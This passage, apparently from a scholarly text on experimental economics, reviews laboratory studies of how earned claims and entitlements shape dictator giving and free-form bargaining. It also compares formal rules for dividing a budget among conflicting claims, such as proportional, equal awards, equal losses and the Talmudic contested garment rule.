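Jakiela found that students at the University of California, Berkeley, divided money differently depending on whether it came from work or luck, while 533 villagers in western Kenya, most of them farmers, made almost no such distinction. A dictator divided money that either she or the recipient had produced, by rolling a die in some sessions and by sorting dried beans for ten minutes in others. The students gave away 16 to 20 percentage points less when they had worked for the money themselves than when they had rolled for it, and 20 to 24 points more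 when the recipient had worked than when the recipient had rolled. If anything, the villagers gave slightly less to recipients who had worked than to those who had rolled, although the difference was not significant in the sample as a whole. It was significant among villagers with less schooling, while those with more schooling gave about the same in both cases.

The villagers did care who had produced the money. They gave 26.5 percent on average when they had rolled the die themselves, and more than 40 percent when the recipient had produced the money, whether by luck or by effort. They recognised something like an entitlement to money a person had produced, but did not treat effort as more deserving than luck. Jakiela points out that an experimenter who compared only a dictator's own windfall with a recipient's earnings would mistake respect for this entitlement for a reward for effort.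 Oxoby and Spraggon made this kind of comparison, so part of the generosity they found towards receivers who had sat an exam may have been respect for ownership rather than for work. Their finding that receivers with higher scores were given larger shares is harder to explain by respect for ownership alone.

### What counts as merit

In most countries, spectators give more to a worker who has performed better than to one who has won a lottery. In these experiments, however, the better performer received $6 and her partner nothing, and the spectators did not know how much better she had done. If she had completed 11 tasks and her partner ten, Konow's formula would give her $3.14. Leaving her with the whole $6 rewards her for winning, which is a different idea of merit from giving her a share in proportion to what she did.

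Many people seem to hold this second idea. In *Fairness in Winner-Takes-All Competitions* (2026), Björn Bartling and four co-authors report two experiments with more than 7,000 Americans on competitions in which the winner takes everything. Participants widely accepted extreme inequality, even when the winner had only just beaten the runner-up. The winning margin had a modest effect and mattered much less than whether the inequality came from performance or something else. Konow's spectators, who saw the number of letters on a form, chose nearly proportional shares, but they were dividing a common pot with no winner. Which idea of merit people apply may depend on whether the money comes as a prize or as a common pot.

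People who share an idea of merit can still disagree about the facts. A meritocrat who thinks that incomes reflect hard work will accept a gap that another meritocrat, who attributes it to luck, finds outrageous. In their 2022 review, Almås and colleagues find signs of self-serving bias in these beliefs too. In the laboratory, the experimenter can announce that a lottery or a better performance caused the difference, but elsewhere the parties have to argue about the cause, and each knows most about her own efforts.

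Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden say that the meaning of merit is an open question. Their spectators learned who had been more productive, but nothing about the workers' abilities or effort. Each of these could support a different claim. The same dispute can arise over A and B's 1,000 kroner. The liberal egalitarian and the libertarian agree that A has earned more than half, so they would vote together in a two-way vote against the strict egalitarian. But they disagree about whether A should get 667 or 800 kroner, and they can only settle who gets the 133 kroner difference by deciding whether a person can deserve a good rate of return.

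## Free-form bargaining when the parties hold unequal claims

The experimenters settled A and B's dispute over 133 kroner by picking one of their two proposals and carrying it out. In free-form bargaining, A and B could each make and refuse offers, and they would go home with nothing unless they agreed on a division. Free-form bargaining is the most direct test of what people will accept, because every agreement is a division that two people with opposed interests have accepted.

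Experimenters can also make the parties equally powerful by paying both of them nothing if they fail to agree. Neither then has a fallback like the controller's $12, and neither has the right to move first. If utility is proportional to money, Nash's solution for such a game is an equal split, and people without claims almost always agreed on one in earlier experiments. If one party has earned a claim and the agreements depart from an equal split, unequal power cannot be the reason.

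An agreement still doesn't show that both parties thought it fair. But the deadline puts pressure on both, and the party with the larger share would lose more by holding out.

### A budget that no longer covers the claims

In 2002 and 2003, United Airlines, close to bankruptcy, negotiated pay cuts with its unions. The cuts ranged from 29 percent for the pilots to 9 percent for the flight attendants. Every group had a claim under the old pay scales, but the company could no longer honour them all. Gächter and Riedl (2003), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, recreated this kind of problem in a laboratory in Vienna.

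First-year students, paired anonymously, played heads of department in an imaginary firm with a salary budget of 2,490 points, worth about 18 euros. The firm had always paid 1,660 points to the head who performed better and 830 to the other. Performance was measured by a quiz of 16 general knowledge questions, and the instructions said that the student with more correct answers had "earned a salary claim" of 1,660. After the quiz, the students learned which of them had won, but not by how much.

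Each student then rolled a die. If the two dice added up to 11 or 12, the firm paid both claims in full. Otherwise the budget fell to 2,050 points, and the firm left the two students to agree on a division. The budget fell for 44 of the 45 pairs. The one-in-twelve chance of full payment gave the students a reason to take the quiz seriously. Once the budget had fallen, however, the claims were not binding, and neither student could collect any points without the other's consent.

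Before bargaining, each student privately wrote down what a neutral arbitrator would consider a fair division of the 2,050 points. The pairs then had 15 minutes to exchange proposals by computer, and could attach messages. The firm "fired" any pair that failed to agree, and both students earned only their show-up fee.

An equal split would give each student 1,025 points, and a proportional split would give the winner two-thirds, or about 1,367. The students' judgments of fairness were much closer to the proportional split. On average, winners thought the winner's fair share was 64.0 percent, and losers thought it was 61.6 percent. Two-thirds was the most common answer, and only a few students thought an equal split was fair.

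The losers' answers are more informative because they went against the losers' own interests. Gächter and Riedl follow Ekkehart Schlicht, who calls the counterpart of an entitlement an obligation, meaning another person's claim that one accepts and is disposed to respect. On average, the losers accepted an obligation to give up almost a quarter of what an equal split would have given them.

The losers may also have rejected an equal split because they were embarrassed to profit from the budget cut, even if they didn't believe that winning a quiz made someone deserve twice as much as the loser. An equal split would have given them 195 points more than the 830 they would have received from the larger budget.

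The difference in quiz scores did little to justify a ratio of two to one. In further sessions with the same quiz, winners averaged only 2.7 more correct answers than losers. If one student answered nine questions correctly and the other six, Konow's formula would give the winner 60 percent. The claims were therefore entitlements under the firm's rule more than measures of desert, since someone in authority had announced what winning was worth, as in Hoffman and Spitzer's contest.

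### How the claims affected the bargaining

Of the 44 pairs, 37 reached an agreement, and the winner's share averaged 60.5 percent. The most common agreement gave the winner two-thirds, and only 11 percent of the agreements were equal splits. The average agreement gave the winner about 1,240 points and the loser about 810, close to the loser's original 830, so the winner bore nearly all of the cut. Pairs who agreed on two-thirds shared the cut in proportion to their original claims.

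Being cleverer and better at haggling does not seem to explain how winners fared, because the number of correct answers predicted neither how much students conceded nor what share they agreed on. If skill were the explanation, it would probably also produce unequal agreements in games without claims, where equal splits are the rule.

The students attached messages to 287 of their 406 proposals, and in 70 of these messages they appealed to fairness or entitlement. The winners mostly argued for a division close to two-thirds because they had performed better. In 13 of their 28 arguments, the losers accepted that better performance justified a larger share, but they usually proposed a smaller share for the winner than the winners did. In the other 15, they argued for an equal split.

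Students' opening offers favored themselves more than the split they privately thought fair. Winners who made an opening offer asked for 71.6 percent on average, although they considered 66.7 percent fair. Losers who made one offered the winner 52.4 percent on average, although they considered 61.1 percent fair. The gap gave both groups room to concede, and it was larger for losers.

In 23 of the 45 pairs, the shares that the two students thought fair for themselves added up to more than the whole budget. These pairs took 737 seconds on average to reach an agreement, compared with 435 seconds for pairs in which the loser would have given the winner more than the winner thought fair. Many agreements came in the last minute, as they often do in bargaining experiments. The winner's and loser's fairness judgments differed by 5.2 percentage points on average in pairs who settled in the last minute,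 and by 0.3 points in pairs who settled earlier.

Gächter and Riedl also measured how readily the students conceded. They divided each concession by the gap between the two current offers. If the winner is asking for 70 percent, the loser is offering her 50, and she comes down to 60, she has closed half the gap, so her concession counts as 0.5. They gave earlier concessions more weight. The further apart the two judgments were, the smaller and later the concessions tended to be (a correlation of −0.48).

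The seven failures are too few to explain with any confidence. The difference in judgments was somewhat larger in the pairs who failed than in those who agreed (4.8 points against 2.0), but chance could easily account for that. The pairs who failed did concede less and start further apart, with opening offers that differed by 27.6 points on average, compared with 13.7 in the others.

Counting failed bargains as zero, winners received 50.9 percent of the budget on average and losers 33.2 percent. If every pair had agreed on an equal split, each student would have received 50 percent. The claims thus reduced the losers' average share by about 17 percentage points but raised the winners' by less than one, because the rest was lost in failed bargains. Even counting the failures, winners with a stronger sense of entitlement tended to receive more (a correlation of 0.33). Insisting on a claim may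 therefore benefit each winner even though winners as a group gain almost nothing from it.

### Judgments from behind a veil of ignorance

The students in these sessions already knew who had won when they judged what was fair. Winners could have adopted a view of fairness that favored them, and any student could have reported as fair the share she planned to ask for. As a control, Gächter and Riedl had another 22 pairs answer the question about the arbitrator before taking the quiz. These students judged from behind a veil of ignorance, since they didn't yet know whether a high share for the winner would help or hurt them.

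Before they knew who would win the quiz, students already favoured a large share for the winner. Those who later won thought a fair share was 61.8 percent, and those who later lost thought it was 62.3 percent. The agreements also gave the winner an average of 62.3 percent. Pairs reached similar agreements whether they stated their views before or after the quiz.

In the control, however, a student's judgment no longer predicted how she bargained. Gächter and Riedl suggest that people commit themselves to a judgment they make when they know what is at stake for them, but can easily revise one they made without knowing. For the losers, the evidence of a change is weak. The correlation between their judgments and the agreed shares was 0.31 in the main sessions and 0.32 in the control, and only the first was statistically significant, because it came from 37 agreements rather than 17. For the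 winners, the correlation fell from 0.55 in the main sessions to −0.29 in the control, a drop too large to attribute to chance. But students in the control also answered the question earlier in the session. Winners in the main sessions answered it just before bargaining, and writing down a figure may itself have made them hold to it.

### Knowing only who did better

Few people outside the laboratory have a claim to an exact amount. In *Performance Information, Production Uncertainty, and Subjective Entitlements in Bargaining*, Karagözoğlu and Riedl (2015) kept the imaginary firm and the quiz but dropped the fixed claims. The two students' combined number of correct answers set the budget, which was 1,390 points for up to ten, 2,050 for 11 to 20, and 2,710 for more. The students, at Maastricht University, had ten minutes to agree and could send proposals but not messages.

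The experimenters varied two things. Some pairs learned which student had done better, though not by how much, and others learned nothing about their performance. For some pairs the quiz alone determined the budget. For others there was a 75 percent chance that the computer would ignore the quiz and pick one of the three budgets at random, and the students never learned whether it had done so. These were the results for the 152 pairs whose scores were not tied:

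| What the pair knew | Fair share for the better performer, in her own view | The same, in her partner's view | Average agreed share | Equal splits | Seconds to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking, output partly random | 53.3% | 57.2% | 50.2% | 74.4% | 269 |
| No ranking, output certain | 54.8% | 54.2% | 51.1% | 67.7% | 271 |
| Ranking, output partly random | 59.4% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 13.9% | 395 |
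| Ranking, output certain | 61.9% | 53.3% | 55.0% | 8.6% | 494 |

Telling the pair who had done better was enough to make equal splits rare, and it lengthened the bargaining by two to four minutes. The better performers gained only a little from it. A 55 percent share of the 2,050-point budget is about 1,130 points, roughly 100 more than an equal split, and those extra points are worth about 70 cents.

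Even without a ranking, students could guess who had done better. When the quiz alone determined the budget, those who believed they had beaten their partner claimed a stronger entitlement when asked in private. Yet all but one of these pairs agreed on an equal split or a nearly equal one. A claim seems to have little effect on an agreement until the other party also knows the facts behind it. A bargainer who is privately sure that she did more has no evidence to show her partner, who may be just as sure of the opposite.

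Partly random output made little difference, even though under the accountability principle people should reward performance less when it probably had no effect on the budget. The better performers' judgments fell by 2.5 percentage points and their partners' by one, but neither change was significant, and the agreed shares were practically the same. Pairs settled about a minute and a half sooner when output was partly random, and they conceded more readily.

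One explanation is that the students were rewarding the better performer for winning rather than for what she had added to the budget, much as Americans in Bartling and colleagues' study accepted large prizes for narrow winners. Another explanation is that no loser could prove that the computer had ignored the quiz. Karagözoğlu and Riedl expect that pairs who knew that chance had set the budget would mostly have split it equally, but they did not run that treatment.

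Individual differences in these judgments affected opening proposals more than final shares. Among pairs who knew the ranking, students who thought a larger share was fair for the winner also proposed a larger share for her at the start. The final shares depended only weakly on either party's judgment. In Vienna, by contrast, the winner's judgment predicted the agreement fairly well.

### Exact claims and vague ones

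Precise claims moved the average agreement about ten percentage points from an equal split in Vienna, while a ranking alone moved it about five points in Maastricht. The most likely reason is that a winner with a claim of 1,660 against 830 can ask for two-thirds and explain why. A winner who knows only that she did better can ask for more than half, but she has no obvious figure to propose, while her partner can always propose 50 percent.

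The experiments also differed in other ways. The Vienna firm had a policy of paying the winner double, a bigger advantage than most people would infer from a ranking. The losers in Maastricht had helped produce the budget, whereas nobody's answers in Vienna added to it. Only the Vienna students could argue their case in messages. Nobody has varied the precision of the claims while holding these other features constant, so the doubling of the effect is at best a rough indication of how much precision matters.

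The higher failure rate in Vienna is harder to explain. Including the control sessions, 12 of the 66 pairs there failed to agree, compared with three of the 74 pairs in Maastricht who knew the ranking. A gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. Yet the parties' views of a fair division differed by seven to nine points on average in Maastricht, and by only two and a half in the main Vienna sessions. Perhaps a party with an exact figure to defend is less willing to give way, even if the other party's figure is close to hers. Even after counting the failures, the better performers in Maastricht who knew the ranking kept 52 to 53 percent of the budget.

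An exact claim may also work as a focal point, a division that stands out enough for each party to expect the other to settle on it. Almost any division can be stable in a game like this. If the loser is sure the winner will hold out for two-thirds, her best reply is to take a third, whether or not she thinks the winner deserves more. Coordination cannot be the whole explanation, because the losers in Vienna also favoured the winner when they answered a private question that did not affect their pay. But it may explain why so many pairs agreed on exactly two-thirds.

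In *On the influence of hard leverage in a soft leverage bargaining game*, Bolton and Karagözoğlu (2016) distinguish "soft leverage", an appeal to a focal point, from "hard leverage", the ability to make a binding commitment. They studied a game in which the parties can appeal to competing focal points, and varied only one bargainer's ability to commit. Opening offers were consistent with the parties' soft leverage. According to Karagözoğlu and Riedl, an earlier model by Bolton and Karagözoğlu predicts that agreements will fall between the competing focal points. The Vienna average of 60.5 percent falls between an equal split and two-thirds.

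### Self-serving bias

When winners and losers disagree about what is fair, each side usually errs in its own favour. This tendency to judge as fair what benefits oneself is called self-serving bias, and some of Konow's dictators seemed to show it. A greedy bargainer who knows she is asking too much can lower her demand without feeling cheated, but a biased one thinks she is being asked to accept an injustice.

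Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, tested whether self-serving judgments of fairness cause costly delay. Their negotiators faced a strike that hurt both sides until they settled, and their judgments of a fair outcome tended to favour their own side. Karagözoğlu and Riedl cite several later studies of this bias, including Luhan, Poulsen and Roos (2013), in which participants bargained freely over money they had produced themselves.

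The best-known experiment is in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995). A motorcyclist sues the driver of a car for $100,000 after an accident. Two participants, one for each side, read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case in Texas, and each knows that the other has read them. They say what settlement they would consider fair and then try to negotiate one. The groups differ in whether participants learn which side they are on before or after they read the testimony.

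Pairs who learned their roles before reading the evidence failed to settle more often than pairs who learned them afterwards. Everyone had the same information, so private knowledge cannot explain the failures. Babcock and colleagues argue that people who know their side interpret the evidence in its favour as they read, so the two parties start bargaining with different ideas of what the case is worth. Participants who learn their role afterwards have already formed a view of the evidence.

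Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Settlement was again less likely when the parties knew their roles before reading the case, but the effect was substantially smaller than in the original. The bias therefore seems real, although the 1995 experiment probably overstates how many settlements the bias prevents.

In a lawsuit, the parties can also be biased about their chances in court. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* notes that litigants often fail to settle when both are optimistic about winning. A plaintiff who expects a large award has a selfish reason to refuse a small settlement, even if she has no view about fairness. The students in Vienna and Maastricht had no court to go to, so a student who held out for what she thought fair could not expect a judge to award it to her.

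Bias in judgments depends on how much room there is for interpretation. The Vienna students had two numbers to go by, and the judgments of winners and losers differed by only 2.4 percentage points. The Maastricht students knew only who had done better, and their judgments differed by 7.1 points when output was partly random and 8.6 when it was certain. Gächter and Riedl had expected a larger difference because their students showed self-serving views in other ways. Losers were more likely than winners to say that luck decides who does better in such a quiz, and even the losers rated their own general knowledge above average.

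More information about who contributed what therefore did not consistently make agreement easier in these experiments. Without any, the parties had little to disagree about and split the money equally. A ranking gave the better performer a claim but left its size open, and each party judged that size in their own favour. Exact figures brought their judgments closer together, but the Vienna pairs with exact figures failed to agree most often.

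Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, in *Creating Convergence*, found that a simple intervention weakened the bias and helped the parties in a legal dispute to settle. Another approach is to look for agreement that the bias obscures. Gantner and Kerschbamer (2016), in *Fairness and efficiency in a subjective claims problem*, studied groups of three who disagreed about how to fairly divide what they had jointly produced, and compared four procedures for turning the members' reports of fair shares into a division.

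Gantner, Horn and Kerschbamer (2013), in *Fair Division in Unanimity Bargaining with Subjective Claims*, compared three bargaining procedures that required unanimous agreement. They asked both the people with a stake and impartial spectators what division would be fair. After correcting the stakeholders' answers for self-serving bias, they found that both groups favored the same allocation. The procedure that came closest to this allocation required each person to propose a share for everybody. Perhaps people find it harder to ask for too much when they must also state what the others would get.

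### When one party's consent is not needed

In all these two-person games, both players must consent to an agreement. A larger group can decide by majority rule, which allows two members of a group of three to divide everything between themselves, whatever the third has contributed. If earned claims matter only because people can refuse an agreement, those claims should lose much of their effect under majority rule.

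In *Multilateral bargaining with subjective claims under majority vs. unanimity rule* (Merkel and Vanberg, 2023), groups produced the money they bargained over by earning points in a quiz. When everyone had to agree, all proposals and agreements lay between an equal split and a split proportional to points. Merkel and Vanberg were surprised that this largely remained true under majority rule.

Gantner and Oexl (2023), in *Respecting entitlements in legislative bargaining*, ran an experiment with 240 participants in Innsbruck. Participants who scored in the top half on a quiz earned four points each, and the rest earned two. Each group of three then divided a sum in euros equal to the product of its members' points plus 12, so two high contributors and one low contributor had 4 × 4 × 2 + 12 = 44 euros to divide. Gantner and Oexl chose this formula so that nobody could say exactly how much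 each person had contributed.

In the majority treatment, all three members proposed a division and the computer picked one proposal, which needed two of the three votes to pass. If it failed, the sum shrank by a fifth and the group tried again. In the dictator treatment, the chosen proposal took effect without a vote. Everyone played ten games with changing partners.

Gantner and Oexl called a proposal extreme if it gave no more than a tenth of the money to anyone whose consent the proposer did not need. The proposer could do without the consent of one other person under majority rule and of both others under dictator rule. Between the first three games and the last three, the share of proposals that were extreme rose from 10 to 37 percent under majority rule and from 18 to 35 percent under dictator rule. When asked beforehand for a fair division, only 1 to 2 percent of participants named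 an extreme one.

Participants who had seen an extreme proposal in an earlier game were more likely to make one themselves. Under majority rule this could be strategic, since they had learned that such proposals pass. But a dictator needs no votes, so dictators had no strategic lesson to learn. Gantner and Oexl conclude that participants also learned what other people considered acceptable. Under either rule, about a third of participants respected the others' entitlements in all ten games, by a loose standard that allowed proposers to favour themselves.

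The two studies may differ because Merkel and Vanberg's groups could calculate a proportional split from their points, while Gantner and Oexl's had only two categories of contribution and a formula designed to blur them. That would fit the stronger effect of exact claims in Vienna. But Gantner and Oexl had no treatment that required unanimity, so their experiment cannot show how much a right to refuse would have protected those left out.

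Under majority rule, contributing more did not protect people from being left out. Proposers who left someone out usually shared the money with a partner who had contributed the same amount as they had. In groups with one high and two low contributors, low contributors who made extreme proposals chose to share with each other 81 percent of the time, leaving the high contributor a tenth or less of the money.

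## Formal rules for dividing by claims

If all the members had accepted a rule beforehand, it could have protected the high contributors whom Gantner and Oexl's majorities left out. The members would still have had to choose the rule, and economists have proposed several that respect claims but divide the money quite differently.

Economists compare these rules in a claims problem, in which several people have claims on a sum too small to meet them all. The creditors of a bankrupt firm face such a problem, as do sons whose father promised them more than he left. Herrero, Moreno-Ternero and Ponti (2009), in *On the Adjudication of Conflicting Claims*, trace the formal literature to a 1982 paper by Barry O'Neill, who took his problem from the Talmud. In the usual notation, the claims c₁, …, cₙ add up to more than the budget E. A rule gives each person an award between zero and her claim, and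 the awards add up to E.

The imaginary firm in Vienna faced this problem when its budget fell to 2,050 points. The winner's claim of 1,660 points and the loser's claim of 830 added up to 440 more than the budget.

### Four rules for 2,050 points

Under the proportional rule, each player receives the same fraction of their claim. Here the fraction is 2,050/2,490, or about 82 percent, so the winner gets 1,367 points and the loser 683.

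The constrained equal awards rule gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody receives more than she claims. Half of the budget is 1,025 points, more than the loser's claim of 830, so she gets her full claim. The winner gets the other 1,220 and bears the whole shortfall.

The constrained equal losses rule subtracts the same amount from every claim, except that no award can fall below zero. Here it subtracts 220 points from each student's claim, which leaves the winner with 1,440 and the loser with 610.

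The contested garment rule comes from a Talmudic case in which two people hold a garment. One claims all of it and the other claims half. The second person concedes half to the first, so they dispute only the other half and split it equally. The first person gets three-quarters. In Vienna, the loser claims 830 points and so concedes 1,220 to the winner, while the winner claims 1,660 and concedes 390 to the loser. They split the disputed 440 points equally, so the winner again gets 1,440 and the loser 610.

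With two claimants, the contested garment rule always agrees with equal losses if neither person claims more than the whole budget. The rules differ sharply if the budget is smaller, as the awards for a budget of 600 points show:

| Rule | Budget of 2,050: winner, loser | Winner's share | Budget of 600: winner, loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1,367, 683 | 66.7% | 400, 200 |
| Constrained equal awards | 1,220, 830 | 59.5% | 300, 300 |
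| Constrained equal losses | 1,440, 610 | 70.2% | 600, 0 |
| Contested garment | 1,440, 610 | 70.2% | 300, 300 |
| Equal split | 1,025, 1,025 | 50% | 300, 300 |

An equal split of 2,050 points gives the loser more than she claims, so it is not a rule in the sense just defined.

The equal awards rule protects small claims. The equal losses rule suits cases in which claims reflect needs, and it suits taxation because it makes after-tax incomes as equal as possible. The argument for the contested garment rule is that both people claim all of the disputed part, so neither has a better case for it.

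Under the proportional rule, nobody gains by splitting or merging claims. Suppose the winner registered her claim under two names, as two claims of 830. Equal awards would then give 683 points to each of three equal claims, and she would collect 1,367 points instead of 1,220. Under equal losses she would lose 73 points by splitting her claim, so small claimants would want to merge theirs. Under the proportional rule she gets 1,367 points however many names she uses. Herrero and colleagues cite a proof that it is essentially the only rule that can't be manipulated in these ways.

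A weakness of the contested garment rule is that its result after a second budget cut depends on which claims are used. Suppose the two students settle on 1,440 and 610, and then the budget falls again, to 1,000 points. The rule gives the winner 585 if they use their original claims, but 695 if they use the salaries they have just settled on as their claims. Each of the other three rules gives the same division either way. Gächter and Riedl (2006), in *Dividing justly in bargaining problems with claims*, report that only those three rules meet this condition together with four others, such as treating equal claims equally.

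These conditions do not determine which of the three rules to use, and the claimants will disagree about the choice. Among all rules under which a larger claim brings at least as large an award and at least as large a loss, equal awards gives the most to the person with the smallest claim, and equal losses gives the most to the person with the largest.

### What people endorse and what they agree on

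The winner's average share in Vienna was 60.5 percent, very close to the 59.5 percent she would get under equal awards. *Fairness in bankruptcy situations* (2015) therefore describes Gächter and Riedl's agreements as closest to that rule, although the most common agreement was proportional.

The pairs could have averaged 60.5 percent without any of them settling near the equal awards division. This would have happened if 63 percent had agreed on two-thirds and the rest on an equal split. In fact, only 11 percent agreed on an equal split, so many pairs must have settled somewhere in between. But those pairs need not have had equal awards in mind, since a pair that settled halfway between an equal and a proportional division would have given the winner 58.3 percent.

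Gächter and Riedl's 2006 study compared the divisions people judge fair with the ones they agree on. It kept the budget of 2,050 points and the total claims of 2,490, but set the two claims at either 1,640 and 850 or 1,980 and 510. In a survey, 59 students said what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. Another 40 pairs earned the claims in a quiz and bargained for real money, with nothing for either side if they failed to agree. The winner's shares were as follows:

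| Claims | Judged fair (average) | Agreed (average) | Proportional | Equal awards | Equal losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,640 and 850 | 65.2% | 57.3% | 65.9% | 58.5% | 69.3% |
| 1,980 and 510 | 75.4% | 58.5% | 79.5% | 75.1% | 85.9% |

With the less unequal claims, the average judgment was almost exactly proportional. With the more unequal claims, the average matched equal awards, but only seven of the 29 individual answers were nearest to equal awards, while 14 were nearest to the proportional division. When 60 other students ranked descriptions of the rules, 46 put the proportional rule first.

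The agreements changed little with the size of the claims. Shifting 340 points of claim from the loser to the winner raised the share that people judged fair for the winner by ten percentage points, but raised the winner's average agreed share by only one. The loser also had more reason to resist a proportional division after this shift, because it would have given her 420 points, compared with 1,025 from an equal split.

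Gächter and Riedl conclude that the agreements came closest to constrained equal awards. They ranked the three rules and the equal split by their distance from each agreement and then averaged the ranks, a method that favours divisions lying between the others. With the more unequal claims, 15 of the 22 agreements were nearest to an equal split and five to constrained equal awards. Constrained equal awards still had the best average rank because it was second nearest in 16 cases. With the less unequal claims, only nine pairs agreed, too few to show which rule fits best. The safer conclusion is that claims move agreements away from an equal split, but by less than people's own judgments of fairness would.

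The proportional rule did much better when people had to coordinate on a rule. Herrero and colleagues put 300 students into groups of three, with claims of 49, 46 and 5 on a budget of 20. In their majority game, each member chose one of the three rules without knowing the others' choices. She received the award under her rule only if at least one other member chose it too. Otherwise, she paid a small fine. In the last ten of 20 rounds, all three members chose the proportional rule 89 percent of the time when the instructions described a bankrupt bank, and 66 percent of the time when the instructions contained only numbers. Groups almost never coordinated on either other rule.

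The choice of claims helped the proportional rule win. That rule gave the middle claimant 9.2, more than she could get under the other rules, and it was second-best for the other two claimants, so it was a natural compromise. An equal split, its main rival in Vienna, was not among the options.

In three other games, the procedure largely decided the division, so whoever designs the procedure may settle the division before anyone argues about fairness. In one game, whenever members chose different rules, each claim shrank to the largest award that any of the chosen rules gave that claimant, and the calculation started again. This process ends in equal awards if even one member chooses the equal-awards rule, so the smallest claimant could always secure the division she preferred. At least 96 percent of the games ended in equal awards. Of two similar procedures, one let the middle claimant secure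 the proportional rule and the other let the largest claimant secure equal losses, and these outcomes were about as common.

People's choice of rule also depends on where the claims come from. Herrero and colleagues gave the same numbers to 164 other students with six different stories. The proportional rule was the most popular choice in every story, but its support ranged from 89 percent for bank depositors to 46 percent for charities that the bank had promised to fund according to their social relevance. In the charities story, 42 percent preferred equal losses, and in a story about sons with promised bequests, 38 percent preferred equal awards. A rule based only on the claims and the budget leaves out differences that many of these students thought important.

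### Claims in bargaining theory

Rules for claims problems do not account for what happens if the parties fail to agree. That makes sense for creditors who must accept a court's decision, but bargainers can walk away. Nash's solution accounts for disagreement but not for claims, so it would split the Vienna budget equally.

One way to combine the two is to drop Nash's condition that parties in identical positions gain equally. The solution then maximises

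(x₁ − d₁)^α (x₂ − d₂)^(1−α),

where α is the weight of the first party. If utility follows money and the parties have M to divide, she receives d₁ + α(M − d₁ − d₂). A weight of one half gives Nash's original result.

Economists usually interpret α as bargaining power, but the winner in Vienna had no more power than the loser. Both disagreement payoffs were zero, so α is the winner's share of the budget. An α of 0.605 reproduces the average agreement and an α of two-thirds reproduces the most common one, but values inferred from the agreements do not explain them. The theory makes a prediction only if α is fixed beforehand, for example at the winner's share of the total claims.

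Chun and Thomson (1992), in *Bargaining problems with claims*, instead add the claims to the bargaining problem as a point outside the set of feasible agreements. Their example is a firm that made commitments to its workers and managers in earlier negotiations and can no longer honour them all. Their proportional solution follows a straight line from the disagreement point towards the claims point and stops at the last feasible agreement. In Vienna the line starts at zero for both students and ends at 1,367 and 683.

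A weight of two-thirds gives the same division, but the two theories differ if one party has a better fallback. Suppose the winner could have had 500 points without an agreement. A weight of two-thirds would give her 1,533. Under Chun and Thomson's solution, the students would share the gains from agreeing in proportion to the amounts by which their claims exceed their fallbacks, 1,160 and 830. The winner would then get 1,404. An experiment with exact earned claims and unequal fallbacks could distinguish between the two theories.

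Karos warns against confusing claims with disagreement points, since a person whose claim goes unmet may still prefer to cooperate. Putting the two claims into Nash's formula in place of the disagreement payoffs gives the winner (2,050 + 1,660 − 830)/2 = 1,440 points. This is the equal losses division, which in effect treats the claims as money the parties already have.

A reference point is a feasible starting position, such as an existing contract, from which the parties measure their gains. In the model that Gupta and Livne proposed in 1988, the solution lies on a straight line from the reference point to an ideal point, where each party gets the most it could if the other received only the disagreement payoff. In Vienna, each student's ideal is the whole 2,050 points. If the reference point is what each student concedes to the other, the winner starts with 1,220 and the loser with 390,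 and the line reaches the budget at 1,367 and 683, which is again the proportional division. If both start from zero, each gets 1,025. The model takes the reference point as given, although the result depends on it. Karagözoğlu and Riedl suggest using the parties' own sense of entitlement to define the ideal point, but they find that models of this kind only partly explain their results.

### When both parties feel entitled to 70 percent

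Weights, claims points and reference points always select some agreement, so they cannot explain why bargaining fails. Birkeland and Tungodden (2013), in *Fairness motivation in bargaining*, allow for failure by using a version of the preferences that Cappelen and colleagues assumed for their students, which weigh money against fairness. If the sum to be divided is 1, a person who receives the share x has utility

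u = x − β(x − s)²,

where s is the share she considers fair for herself and β is the weight she gives to fairness. If there is no agreement, her utility is zero. The smallest share she will accept is therefore

(1 + 2βs − √(1 + 4βs))/(2β).

Suppose two people each think they deserve 70 percent of the money, and both have a weight of 20. An equal split is worth 0.5 to each of them, but it falls 0.2 short of what they consider fair, which lowers their utility by 20 × 0.2² = 0.8. That leaves each with a utility of −0.3, so both would rather have nothing. By the formula, each insists on at least 53.6 percent. No division can give both that much, so they fail to agree, although any division would have made both richer.

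With these views of fairness, deadlock is certain once both weights exceed 12.5. Birkeland and Tungodden cite average estimates of 6.0 and 7.7 from other experiments. Two people with a weight of 7.7 would both accept anything from 46 to 54 percent, so a disagreement of this size would not stop them from settling. A wider disagreement might prevent a settlement at similar weights. In Birkeland and Tungodden's example, one person thinks he deserves 80 percent and the other thinks she deserves 75, and a weight of 8 on each side is enough to rule out any agreement.

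The model makes receiving too much as unpleasant as receiving too little, which produces odd results at high weights. Someone with a weight of 20 who thinks 70 percent is fair would rather have nothing than 95 percent. The model also assumes that a person who walks away no longer minds the unfairness. Birkeland and Tungodden acknowledge that this assumption is debatable. If leaving with nothing also felt unfair, people would accept worse offers and deadlock would be rarer.

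The model predicts the average agreement in Vienna well, which gave the winner 60.5 percent. On average, the students thought 62.8 percent was fair for the winner. If both members of a pair held that view, the Nash solution for these preferences would give the winner 61.0 percent with a weight of 6.0 and 61.3 percent with a weight of 7.7. But the model does not explain the seven pairs who failed to agree. With a weight of 7.7 and the average views of winners and losers, both students should have accepted any share for the winner between 41 and 78 percent.

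Birkeland and Tungodden also observed no deadlock over principle in their experiment. Participants typed text at a high or low rate of pay, then took turns proposing how to divide a sum that shrank by 4 percent after each refusal. All 15 pairs with the same output and pay split equally. Of the 97 pairs who differed in either, 51 percent agreed on an unequal division. Bargaining lasted more than five rounds in 22 of these pairs, compared with one of the 15. Concerns about fairness apparently prolonged bargaining without preventing a settlement.

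The model shows how a given view of fairness affects a bargain, but it cannot explain why people hold that view, such as why a student thinks that winning a quiz is worth two-thirds of a salary budget.

### Fairness and power

Birkeland and Tungodden also prove that if each party's bargaining weight equals the share that both consider fair for that party, the parties will agree on the fair division no matter how much they care about fairness. A fair agreement may therefore result from bargaining power alone.

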